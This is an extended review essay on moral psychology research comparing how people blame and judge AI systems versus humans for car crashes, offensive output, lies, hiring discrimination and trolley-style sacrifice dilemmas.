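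People blamed the autonomous system more than the human for the illegal manoeuvre. They blamed it more for the legal one only in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian or a deer suddenly appeared in the road. In calmer situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, there was no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that in an emergency everyone agrees the driver has to act, so people judge how well the driver did it and expect more from a machine, whereas when there is time to think, they judge whether the driver should have done it at all.

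The outcome also made a large difference to blame. The legal manoeuvre received an average of 3.9 out of 10 after a collision and 2.2 after a near miss, and the illegal one received 5.5 and 2.9.

The emergency stories resemble Hidalgo and colleagues' falling-tree scenario, in which something unexpected also forces the vehicle to swerve and someone gets hurt. In both, people judged the machine more harshly than the human driver, although one study asked about blame and the other about wrongness and liking.

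| What happened | Who people judged more harshly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Driverless car | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| One error, lone driver | Driverless car slightly, or neither | Franklin and colleagues; Awad and colleagues |
| One error, shared car | Whichever driver made it | Awad and colleagues |
| Two errors, shared car | Human, by about 3 to 17 points out of 100 | Awad and colleagues |
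| Deliberate choice, illegal | Driverless car | Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues |
| Deliberate choice, legal | Driverless car in emergencies, otherwise neither | Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues |

People judge the human more harshly in only one row, where a human and a machine share a car and both make a mistake. So whether there is a human in the car to blame seems to matter at least as much as whether bad luck or error caused the accident. However, the study of partly automated cars contradicts the result in that row.

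### Reactions to real crashes

Two early fatal crashes resemble the missed interventions. In 2016, neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry, and the driver died. In 2018, an Uber test car and its backup driver both failed to brake in time for Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona. Awad and colleagues point out that the press focused on the humans. A rumour spread that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it, and coverage of the Uber crash focused on the distracted backup driver.

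Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory. But it involves only two crashes, and press coverage doesn't measure public opinion. The coverage also helped prompt their research, so it isn't an independent test of the results.

A robotaxi carrying passengers has no backup driver to blame, so the stories about lone drivers are a better guide. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) lists three collisions in which it says driverless cars were at fault. The first is the Uber crash. In the second, in 2023, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. In the third, in 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. The article blames the cars even though humans played a part in the first two collisions. It is only one article, but it shows that the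 human doesn't always take the blame.

People also judge robotaxis before they know what happened. In April 2026, a video spread online showing a Waymo stop near a four-car pile-up and then drive away. According to The Auto Wire's *Waymo Robotaxi Seen Near Violent Four-Car Crash, Drives Away Calmly* (2026), some viewers immediately blamed the Waymo and wanted the company's cars off the road, while others weren't sure. This resembles the extra blame the self-driving car received in Stojilović and colleagues' unexplained collision, though an online argument doesn't show how many people took each side.

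Most of the experiments describe a car that hits somebody, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge a car that somebody else hits. Real crashes are often of the second kind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. Waymo's cars also had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, counting those that people would normally report to the police, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

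Surveys give clearer evidence about fear of self-driving cars than about blame. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reported that 73% of American drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle after the fatal crashes of 2018, up from 63% in late 2017. In Axios' *Poll* (2026), 58% of Denver voters who had never taken a driverless taxi said they were unlikely to take one, and 32% said they probably would. Someone who refuses to ride may still think a particular crash was the other driver's fault, so these figures can't confirm or refute the experiments.

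In February 2026, only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Most people therefore judge a robotaxi crash from somebody else's description, much as study participants judge a vignette. But news reports and videos of real crashes can include upsetting details that researchers leave out, and people hear others' opinions before forming their own.

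## How do people judge an AI that causes offence?

People judge a blasphemous joke largely by what they think it expresses, because it doesn't injure anyone the way a car crash does. This makes it unclear how they will judge an offensive AI. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and shut it down after sixteen hours because conversations with the public had led it to deny the Holocaust. Tay presumably had no opinion about the Holocaust, whereas a person who wrote the same things usually would, so people might judge the person more harshly.

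### Advertisements, comedy and theatre

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote six stories about creative work that upsets people. In three of them, a company asks a marketer or an "AI marketing system" for an advertisement. A clothing company wants an image that combines rivalry and love, a public transport company wants a joke based on the word "riding", and a fashion company wants to illustrate addiction to clothes. Participants saw the resulting images and read that these had caused shock and outrage.

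The other stories involve a comedian, an artist and a songwriter, or AI systems doing the same jobs. The comedian writes a TV sketch about a sexual act between God and the devil. The artist prepares a performance in which actors behave like animals for half an hour, crawling around naked and urinating on stage. The songwriter plagiarises lyrics from lesser-known artists.

People saw more intention in the human's work than in the AI's, but in five of the six stories they judged the human and the AI similarly. For example, they disliked the marketeer and the AI marketing system about equally and thought neither was more moral. They were still keen to replace the AIs with humans, and they put more of the responsibility on the company when an AI had done the work.

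The exception was plagiarism, where people judged the human songwriter as slightly less moral than the AI. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving of humans when the offence is unfair, as plagiarism is, than when it is indecent. One small difference in one story is weak evidence for that, though their stories about biased hiring test the idea more directly. It is unclear from the story whether either songwriter knew the lyrics were stolen, so people may also have assumed that the human knew and that the AI had merely reused parts of the songs it learned from.

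People judged the comedian no more harshly than the comedy software, which is surprising because they thought the comedian had acted more intentionally. Perhaps intention doesn't count against someone whose job includes provoking people. A comedian may have a good reason to shock an audience, but it is hard to think of a good reason to steal lyrics. The averages could also hide disagreement. If devout participants judged the comedian more harshly than the software, and others gave the comedian credit for daring, the two reactions would cancel out.

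### Flags and anthems

National symbols raise the question of meaning more sharply. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that burning the American flag is legal because it is an act of communication. A machine that damages a flag may not be communicating anything. Hidalgo and colleagues tested how people judge such a machine with four stories:

| What happens | Intention | Wrongness | Liking |
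|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner or robot cleans a bathroom floor with an old national flag and throws it away | Strong for the human | Human worse | Robot higher |
| An operator or algorithm interrupts the anthem to announce that a badly parked car is about to be towed | Strong for the human | Human slightly worse | Human not disliked more |
| An operator or algorithm plays the wrong anthem for a visiting team | Seen as unintentional | Human no worse | Human higher |
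| A demolition crew fails to notice a flag on a school's flagpole and buries it in the rubble | Alike | Alike | Alike |

People judge the human worst in the first story, where a flag is used to clean a floor, but the human loses that disadvantage as the act looks less deliberate. Cleaning with a flag is unlikely to be an accident, while someone could play the wrong anthem just by pressing the wrong button. In the anthem story, people liked the human more than the algorithm, just as they liked the human driver more after an accident.

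The demolition story fits this explanation less well, because if people forgive humans for honest mistakes, they should have preferred the human crew to the autonomous machines. However, the human crew also used heavy machinery, so the two versions were more alike than in the other stories. A crew may also attract less sympathy than one embarrassed operator.

It is also unclear what participants meant when they called the cleaner's action intentional. The cleaner meant to use that piece of cloth, but may not have meant to insult the country. The important difference may be that a cleaner knows what a flag stands for, while a robot may detect only a rag. Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment is consistent with this, since participants blamed the robot less if it had no concept of pollution.

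### Insults, disobedience and a battery in a morgue

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) covers a wider range of offences. Maninger and Shank adapted 18 one-sentence stories about people behaving badly so that the offender was an artificial agent, such as a robot, a website or a smart home system. They wrote three stories for violations of each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty.

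In the first study, 135 people each read six of the AI stories, one per foundation. On average, they rated the wrongness of the AI's behaviour at 3.37 on a five-point scale. The original stories about humans had averaged 3.60, but those ratings came from another research team's participants several years earlier, and some of the stories had changed a lot. For example, in one original a morgue employee eats a pizza off a dead body, while in the AI version a robot leaves its spare battery on the body to charge.

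Maninger and Shank made the comparison fairer in their second study by turning the AI stories back into human ones with as few changes as possible, so that a person now left the spare battery on the body. They randomly assigned 281 people to read either the human or the AI versions. The gap in wrongness ratings shrank to 0.15 points (3.56 for humans and 3.41 for AIs, p = .026), but the gap in blame was about ten times as large (3.88 for humans and 2.34 for AIs).

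Participants also chose which kind of moral violation each story described, or said that nothing in it was wrong. They picked "not wrong" for 21.9% of the AI stories and 17.7% of the human ones. They picked a different violation from the one the researchers had in mind for 28.1% of the AI stories and 21.6% of the human ones. The remaining answers, which matched the intended violation, varied considerably:

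| Intended violation | Example with an AI | Match, human version | Match, AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A weight-loss kiosk comments to a woman on how fat she looks in her jeans | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Unfairness | A robot referee makes bad calls to help its favoured team | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Betrayal | A robot mascot boos its own school's team | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| Subversion of authority | A smart home system turns up the TV while its user talks about his military service | 56.4% | 20.7% |
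| Degradation | A robot charges its battery on a dead body | 50.3% | 42.6% |
| Oppression | An automated personnel system bans bright colours at work | 52.7% | 34.4% |

Only the differences for subversion and oppression are statistically reliable. Maninger and Shank's explanation is that people don't think of machines as having a place in a human hierarchy, so they don't readily see a machine as defying a superior or bullying an inferior. In the subversion stories, 39.1% of answers about the AI were that nothing was wrong, compared with 18.1% of those about the human.

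Part of this difference may come from the wording. The human drowns out a boss by turning up the TV, while the smart home system drowns out its user. An employee owes a boss some deference, but it is less clear what a smart home system owes anyone. A TV that suddenly gets louder also sounds like a fault. People could therefore have judged the two versions differently even if they hold humans and machines to the same rules.

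### Does an insult need someone who means it?

When a colleague tells a woman that she looks like a bulldog, it hurts partly because she learns what the colleague thinks of her. A parrot that repeats the same words has no opinion of her. If people think of an AI as more like the parrot, they should find its insults less offensive than the same insults from a person.

Some evidence supports this. Maninger and Shank's participants described the human's behaviour as intentional in 81.7% of cases and the AI's in only 44.2%. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found a similar pattern using stories based on wrongs that people had actually encountered from AIs. Participants judged the humans' behaviour to be more wrong, intentional and blameworthy than the AIs', and often explained that the AI was only doing what someone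 had programmed it to do. When the wrongdoer was human, they either held that person fully responsible or excused the behaviour as a mistake.

People also seem to care less about what an AI thinks of them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), Raveendhran and Foulk studied people who received emotional support after minor upsets such as a rude comment. People supported by an AI were less afraid that their supporter would think badly of them than people supported by a human. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people don't expect an AI to have social motives for judging anyone. Someone who doesn't fear an AI's low opinion may not be much hurt by its insults, though the experiments didn't test responses to insults from an AI.

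The small gap in wrongness is harder to reconcile with the idea that an insult needs someone to mean it, because people should then have found the kiosk's remark about the jeans much less wrong than a human's. Maninger and Shank did find a reliable difference for the harm stories, two of which are about insults and the third about jabbing a dog. But one of the insults differed between the human and AI versions. The human tells a woman that she looks like an overweight bulldog in a photo, while the AI is a website that labels her selfie as an overweight bulldog. Participants could easily have taken the label for a software error.

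The gap in blame may also reflect how far people think each agent could have changed the outcome. On a four-point scale, participants rated this ability at 3.60 for humans and 2.01 for AIs. The rating predicted blame about twice as strongly as intention did (standardised coefficients of 0.48 and 0.23). Once Maninger and Shank took account of ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness, the difference in blame between humans and AIs nearly vanished. So people may blame a rude AI less mainly because they think it couldn't have acted differently, and to a lesser extent because they think it didn't mean what it said.

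*Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* accepts that intent is central to how philosophers define an insult, but argues that how seriously we take a slur should depend on its effect on the target. A racist word has the same history whoever or whatever produces it, and an AI that uses one has usually learned it from human writing. On this view, the parrot comparison is misleading because the AI's words reveal a real opinion held by some of the people whose writing it was trained on.

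A direct test would vary what the agent understands. In the flag story, some participants could read that the robot recognises the flag and knows what it means to the family, and others that the human cleaner has recently arrived from abroad and takes it for a scrap of cloth. If people still judged the human more harshly than the robot when both understood the flag's meaning, understanding couldn't be the whole explanation. If they condemned the robot equally whether or not it understood, that would be strong evidence against the idea that offence needs an offender.

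### Sarcasm and lies

Sarcasm is a useful test of whether people attribute intentions to an AI, because a seemingly sarcastic remark is just a mistake if nobody intended the sarcasm. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed 59 Mandarin speakers short exchanges in Chinese. In one, somebody says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" About half the participants believed the replies came from a person, and the rest believed they came from an AI companion.

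Participants called the mismatched replies ironic 842 times when they came from a person and 634 times when they came from the AI. They attributed the mismatch to misunderstanding 177 times for the person and 455 times for the AI. When they did judge a reply ironic, they were about as likely to hear it as sarcastic rather than humorous whether it came from the AI or the person. People therefore sometimes mistake an AI's sarcasm for misunderstanding, but they usually recognise it. Rao and colleagues did not ask how wrong or hurtful participants found the replies.

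People can judge a lie the same way whether a human or a robot tells it. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 Americans about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or a robot that makes its own decisions. A guest asks for the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she isn't in the hotel. When she was in fact there, 92% of participants said that the human Ken had lied, and 92% said that the robot had. They also blamed the two about equally.

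In other versions, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so Ken's statement was accidentally true. Here 75% still said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. But people were clearly more willing to say that the human had intended to deceive the guest than that the robot had.

Kneer's results show that people don't automatically go easier on a machine. The results are still compatible with the idea that meaning matters, because Kneer's story states what Ken knows and thinks, whereas readers of the flag story have to guess what the robot knows. Similarly, once Stojilović and colleagues told participants what a taxi driver and a self-driving car had each wanted and foreseen, the difference in blame between them disappeared.

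Some deceptions are possible only for a machine. Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that people in one study accepted a robot's lie if it spared someone pain, but not if it concealed or exaggerated what the robot could do. In one scenario, a factory robot complains to its colleagues that it will be sore tomorrow. Only 27.1% of respondents found this acceptable, according to QUT, an Australian university. A human who said the same thing after a hard shift would probably be telling the truth, so comparing reactions to the same words from a human and a robot would not be fair. Some researchers object to such pretended feelings because they can leave people open to manipulation, according to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*.

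When an AI causes offence in a conversation, people can also criticise the user. In interviews reported in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants often faulted the person talking to the AI for arguing with it, writing poor prompts or not switching to another model. Some found the AI's behaviour funny and felt sorry for the user. The older stories leave out this criticism of the user because the cleaning robot's family and the comedy show's viewers didn't prompt the behaviour.

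Hidalgo and colleagues published their stories in 2021, before chatbots were part of everyday life. Their book illustrates AI fiction with a Harry Potter chapter in which a villain wears a shirt saying that Hermione has forgotten how to dance. A participant who imagined comedy software of that quality could easily have taken a blasphemous sketch for an accident. Someone who uses a chatbot every day now might expect the software to detect that the sketch was offensive. But familiarity may not make people see more intention in what a machine writes. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an AI's irony as about as intentional as a human's, even though that AI predated today's language models.

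## Is discrimination by an AI judged less harshly than discrimination by a person?

When a hiring manager rejects nearly every woman who applies, people tend to suspect the manager of prejudice against them. Software that does the same thing keeps just as many women from getting the job, but it is harder to suspect software of disliking anyone. Discrimination is therefore a good test of the idea, raised by the plagiarism story, that people judge humans more harshly than AIs when the offence is unfair.

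### Hiring, admissions, pay and policing

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote 24 stories about discrimination. In each story, a new manager or algorithm screens job candidates, a recruiter or algorithm evaluates university applicants, a manager or algorithm decides pay rises, or a squad of police officers or police robots patrols a high-crime neighbourhood. An audit then examines how Hispanic, African American or Asian people were treated. In half of the stories, it finds discrimination against the group, for example that Hispanic candidates were never selected even when they were as well qualified as others. In the other half, it finds that the group was treated more fairly than under the previous system.

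In every unfair story, people saw more intention in the human's behaviour than in the algorithm's and held the human more responsible. The moral ratings differed much less. People judged the human's actions less moral and more harmful in several stories, most clearly in university admissions. The gap was slightly larger when the victims were African American or Hispanic than when they were Asian. Hidalgo and colleagues call these patterns "relatively weak". People still preferred to replace the biased human with another person rather than an algorithm.

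When the newcomer corrected earlier discrimination, people were somewhat more willing to promote the human than the AI. Otherwise they judged the two much alike, except in policing, where they rated human officers much better than robots on several questions. The policing gap may have little to do with how much credit people give for fairness, because they may dislike the idea of robots policing a neighbourhood however fairly the robots do it.

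Readers may also have understood "biased" differently in the two versions. The admissions story says only that the recruiter or algorithm is biased against a group, which could suggest hostility in the recruiter but merely lopsided results from the algorithm. Lopsided results aren't always easy to call unfair. Hidalgo and colleagues give the example of a lender with two groups of applicants, in which 40% of group A and 20% of group B would repay a loan. If each group has 100 people, the lender could choose either of these policies:

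- Lend to 20 people in each group. Both groups get the same share of loans, but 20 people in A who would have repaid get nothing.
- Lend to everyone who would repay. No reliable borrower misses out, but A gets 40 loans and B gets 20.

A lender that makes any loans at all can satisfy both ideas of fairness only by lending to some people who won't repay.

### The outrage gap

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), looked at emotional reactions in eight studies. They based their scenarios on a program that Amazon developed to screen CVs. It marked down applicants who had attended certain women's colleges or whose CVs contained phrases like "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and says it never used it.

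In the second study, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a company that hired almost none of the many women who applied for its engineering jobs. Either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women lower ratings in the first round. Participants rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were by the discrimination, and their answers averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium.

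The researchers first ran this study with 240 people and found no reliable gap (p = .098), so they recruited more. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. But they registered the extension publicly before running it, and the final result was far from borderline (p < .001).

Five more studies of race, age and gender discrimination also found less outrage at an algorithm than at a person, with gaps from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The 0.80 gap came from the smallest sample, of 122 people, and the 0.26 gap came from a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in the UK, so the gap among the general public is probably closer to 0.26.

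*Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports that people are less keen to punish discrimination by an algorithm than discrimination by a person. *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management* (Moritz and Wehner, 2026) also found that people viewed algorithmic discrimination less negatively. Participants associated algorithmic discrimination with biased data and opacity, and human discrimination with favouritism.

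### Prejudice in a program

Bigman and colleagues attribute this to people seeing less prejudice behind an algorithm's decision. Prejudice is a motive, which is different from an intention. A manager may intend to reject women because he dislikes them or because he thinks they will leave the job sooner, and people may be angrier about the first reason than the second.

In the first study, 230 people judged the same kind of story. They largely agreed that discrimination had taken place, rating it at 80 out of 100 for the algorithm and 89 for the human. Their ratings of prejudice as the motive differed more, at 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the human. In the second study, the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much prejudice people saw. This is only a correlation, though, and people who are already angry may be quicker to see prejudice.

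Bigman and colleagues therefore tried to change how much prejudice people saw. In the sixth study, 783 people read about discrimination at Amazon by a human or an algorithm. Some also learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, or from one that was founded by women and paid men and women equally.

| Who or what discriminated | Prejudice seen (out of 7) | Outrage (out of 7) |
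|---|---|---|
| HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

An algorithm with sexist makers provoked as much outrage as a human. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but people may simply have been angry at the sexist company. The seventh study avoided that problem by leaving out the programmers. It described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions. People saw more prejudice in the humanlike algorithm (60 out of 100, against 46) but were no more outraged by it. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more trusting and forgiving of humanlike machines, and that the two effects cancelled out. That may be right, but they had predicted more outrage, so the result leaves some doubt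 about how much the motive matters.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Perhaps they imagined sexist programmers, which would fit the results in the table, but this is a guess.

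Ignorance of how algorithms work doesn't seem to explain why people judge discrimination by an algorithm less harshly. In a study of 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew a lot about AI were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, while those who said they knew little showed no difference.

The gap may be smaller among people whose own group is discriminated against. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm rather than a human discriminated against women, while the difference among women fell just short of statistical significance (p = .052). In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied people from groups protected by discrimination law. These people reacted more negatively to an algorithm if they thought it sorted people into social categories as a human would.

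### Explaining where the bias came from

If people are angry about motives, an explanation that rules out a bad motive should calm them. Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich, tested this with a story about bank loans. Their experiment had 310 participants, most of them university students in Switzerland (Dolan, 2026, *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*).

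Each participant read about a bank employee and an AI system that each rated loan applications from one to five stars. Only the applications with the most stars went to the bank's credit specialists. An audit found that both the employee and the AI had given fewer stars to applicants with foreign-sounding names than to applicants with domestic-sounding names and similar finances.

Half of the participants also read an explanation for the discrimination. The AI had learned from lending data from decades when people with migration backgrounds earned less and banks considered them less creditworthy. Working at the bank through the same decades had shaped the employee's judgement. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust on a seven-point scale.

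People were less outraged by the AI than by the employee, and explaining the AI's bias reduced their outrage at it further. Everyone read both stories and could compare the employee with the AI, which may have made the difference between them more noticeable than it would be in a single news report.

The finding is awkward for regulators who want banks to explain their algorithms, because a bank could face less anger after honestly explaining where its AI's bias came from, without having fixed anything. But the content of the explanation matters. Bigman and colleagues' participants were angrier when they learned that an algorithm came from a sexist company than when they learned it came from an egalitarian one. An explanation that mentioned a bank manager who had ignored warnings about the old data might well make people angrier too.

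### What the company gets away with

An algorithm can't lose its reputation or pay damages, so it matters more whether people also judge the company that uses it less harshly. In Bigman and colleagues' third study, 458 people rated their outrage at a company, AeonTech, before and after learning about the discrimination. Before, they were more outraged if the company screened applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than if it used a human (11). Afterwards, the ratings were 65 and 60, which were not reliably different. Outrage rose less when an algorithm was responsible, but the company was judged no less harshly in the end because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start.

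In the fourth study, which asked about blame and punishment as well as anger, participants did judge a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm (54 against 60). They also gave companies that hired unusually many women less praise if an algorithm was the reason (42 against 51). Hidalgo and colleagues' participants likewise gave extra credit to humans who corrected a bias. However, the algorithm and the HR specialist in the praise scenarios had both rated women more highly than men, which some participants may have seen as another kind of discrimination.

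The eighth study found a larger difference in legal liability. The researchers told 225 men that women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. The men's agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when an HR specialist had.

The men wouldn't necessarily let a company off whenever it blamed its software. The researchers had told them that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so it was reasonable to ask whether anyone had been prejudiced. American law also allows claims of disparate impact, which don't depend on intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer's policies can violate Title VII because of their discriminatory outcomes. A lawsuit over Workday's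 hiring software, which many of the largest US banks use, raises the question of who is liable when an AI tool has a disparate impact, according to Crosman (2026), in *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*. An experiment about a disparate impact claim would show whether people still favour the company with the algorithm when its motives are legally irrelevant.

### Less anger, less protest?

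Bigman and colleagues worry that discrimination by algorithms will go unnoticed and unopposed because it makes people less angry than discrimination by a person. *AI as moral cover* adds that technical efforts to remove bias don't address the psychology that lets people use AI in discriminatory ways. An algorithm may also do more harm, since it could turn away thousands of applicants while one HR specialist might turn away hundreds.

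Less anger doesn't always mean less protest. *Outrage at individual bigotry may undermine support for systemic racial justice* (Petrova, 2025) describes research suggesting that some White Americans who voice outrage at a particular bigot feel less guilty about racial privilege, and are then less motivated to support wider change. A biased algorithm gives them no bigot to denounce, so it might leave that motivation intact. People also aren't always more lenient toward machines. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. But retaliating against an unfair machine is different from protesting on behalf of a stranger who didn't get a job.

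One reply to the worry is that a prejudiced person deserves more anger than a biased algorithm. A loan officer who turns someone down out of contempt wrongs that person through both the refusal and the contempt, while an algorithm only refuses the loan. Bigman and colleagues don't call the gap irrational, and they point out that algorithms may discriminate less than people do and that algorithmic biases are easier to correct.

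This reply is persuasive about anger at the algorithm. But it doesn't justify doing less for the applicant, who needs the loan just as much either way, or excuse a bank that could have prevented the harm by checking its software.

The two views therefore have different implications for remedies. If people are only reacting to the motive, they should want as much compensation and reform after discrimination by an algorithm as after discrimination by a person, but if they care less about the harm itself, they should want less. Participants in the Norwegian study said whether the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, and their answers did not differ reliably between the algorithm and the human. This is only weak evidence for the reply, because a study of 155 people has a more than 40% chance of missing a difference as large as the one it found in outrage.

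A stronger test would also include a human without prejudice, such as an HR specialist who follows a scoring sheet without realising that it puts women at a disadvantage. If people were still angrier at this specialist than at an algorithm using the same sheet, prejudice couldn't justify the difference. Participants could then decide how much of a fixed sum to give the rejected women. If they gave less when an algorithm had done the scoring, the lack of a person to blame would leave the women with less money for the same harm.

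## Do people want an AI to sacrifice one person to save several?

People disagree about whether an agent should sacrifice one person when that is the only way to save several others. Researchers can therefore ask whether people want an AI to choose differently from a human, as well as whether they blame it differently afterwards. Studies of discrimination mostly measure how angry people are about it, because few people would defend rejecting applicants for being women.

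### The repairman and the robot

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) sets the trolley dilemma in a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is about to hit a wall, which would kill them all. A repairman or an advanced repair robot is at a switch that can send the train onto a side rail, where it would kill a single miner. That miner is wearing a headset because of a noisy power tool, which makes it hard for readers to suppose that a shouted warning would save the miner.

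In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to divert the train. They also blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was allowed to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

People might blame the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing, even if they think both should divert the train. They might forgive the repairman if he can't bring himself to kill a colleague.

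Hidalgo and colleagues may also overstate the result about blame when they say that people liked utilitarian robots and disliked utilitarian humans. As Zhang and colleagues describe the results, the robot got almost as much blame for doing nothing as for diverting the train. People may have been lenient towards a human repairman who did nothing, without liking a robot that kills one miner to save four.

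### Repeating the experiment

Hidalgo and colleagues put the same questions to 200 people on Mechanical Turk. They found only a slight effect in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. The original experiments averaged 158 participants each, so a repeat with 200 people should have had a fair chance of detecting a large effect.

The effect was stronger in another version, in which the person on the side track was a relative of the agent at the switch. But this changes the dilemma, because most people think a man has special duties to his own daughter, and it is hard to see how a robot could have such duties. People may therefore want a robot to be impartial without wanting it to be more utilitarian in general.

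Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three more studies that found this difference in blame. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more for failing to intervene.

Later evidence gives less support to the difference in expectations. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) describes a 2025 paper in *Cognition* by Malle and coworkers, which covers thirteen studies. That paper found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like this one, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Malle and coworkers, who first reported both differences, now have good evidence only for the difference in blame.

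*Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (Chu and Liu, 2023) reports that people applied similar, utilitarian norms to humans and robots in the trolley dilemma. Chen and Xie gave the mine-train story to 1,002 American adults. Of those who judged the repairman, 71.1% said he was permitted to divert the train, and the same percentage said so for the robot. When asked whether the agent should divert it, 73.1% said yes for the repairman and 78.7% for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .143).

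That result doesn't rule out a difference between the two. With about 250 people judging each agent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other. People may expect somewhat more of robots, but large majorities want both the robot and the repairman to divert the train.

Unlike Chen and Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked about blame. Their results only partly match those of Malle and coworkers. In Zhang's experiments, half of the students read that the agent had made the sacrifice, and half read that it had done nothing. The first experiment used the switch, and the second used a footbridge, from which the agent could push someone into the trolley's path. In the third, 236 students judged both dilemmas. The table shows average blame out of 100.

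| Dilemma | Human acts | Human does nothing | AI acts | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, first experiment | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Footbridge, second experiment | 52.3 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.9 |
| Switch, third experiment | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Footbridge, third experiment | 62.0 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 38.9 |

In the first experiment, students blamed the AI more than the railway worker whether or not it acted, and slightly more so when it did. This seems to reflect unease about an AI controlling the switch at all, more than a demand for sacrifice. In the third experiment, students no longer blamed the AI more overall. In the switch case, they on average blamed the worker more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the AI equally for both. This pattern resembled the 2015 results but was not statistically reliable.

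In the switch dilemma, the claim that people expect a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expect a human to has not held up. There is more support for the claim that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but most of it comes from the team that first made the claim.

People don't always blame an AI more than a human for declining to kill. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Malle and coworkers in which a human pilot or an AI is ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying, although holding back from the attack is much like a robot declining to flip a switch that would kill one person to save several.

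### Pushing someone off a footbridge

People may expect similar things of humans and AI at the switch because most already favour the sacrifice, whoever makes it. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff (2025), who suggest that differences between humans and machines are unlikely to appear in such dilemmas. The footbridge dilemma leaves more room for a difference because people are much more reluctant to approve of the sacrifice. One person still dies to save five, but the agent uses the victim's body to stop the trolley, whereas at the switch the victim's death is a side effect of steering the trolley away from the others.

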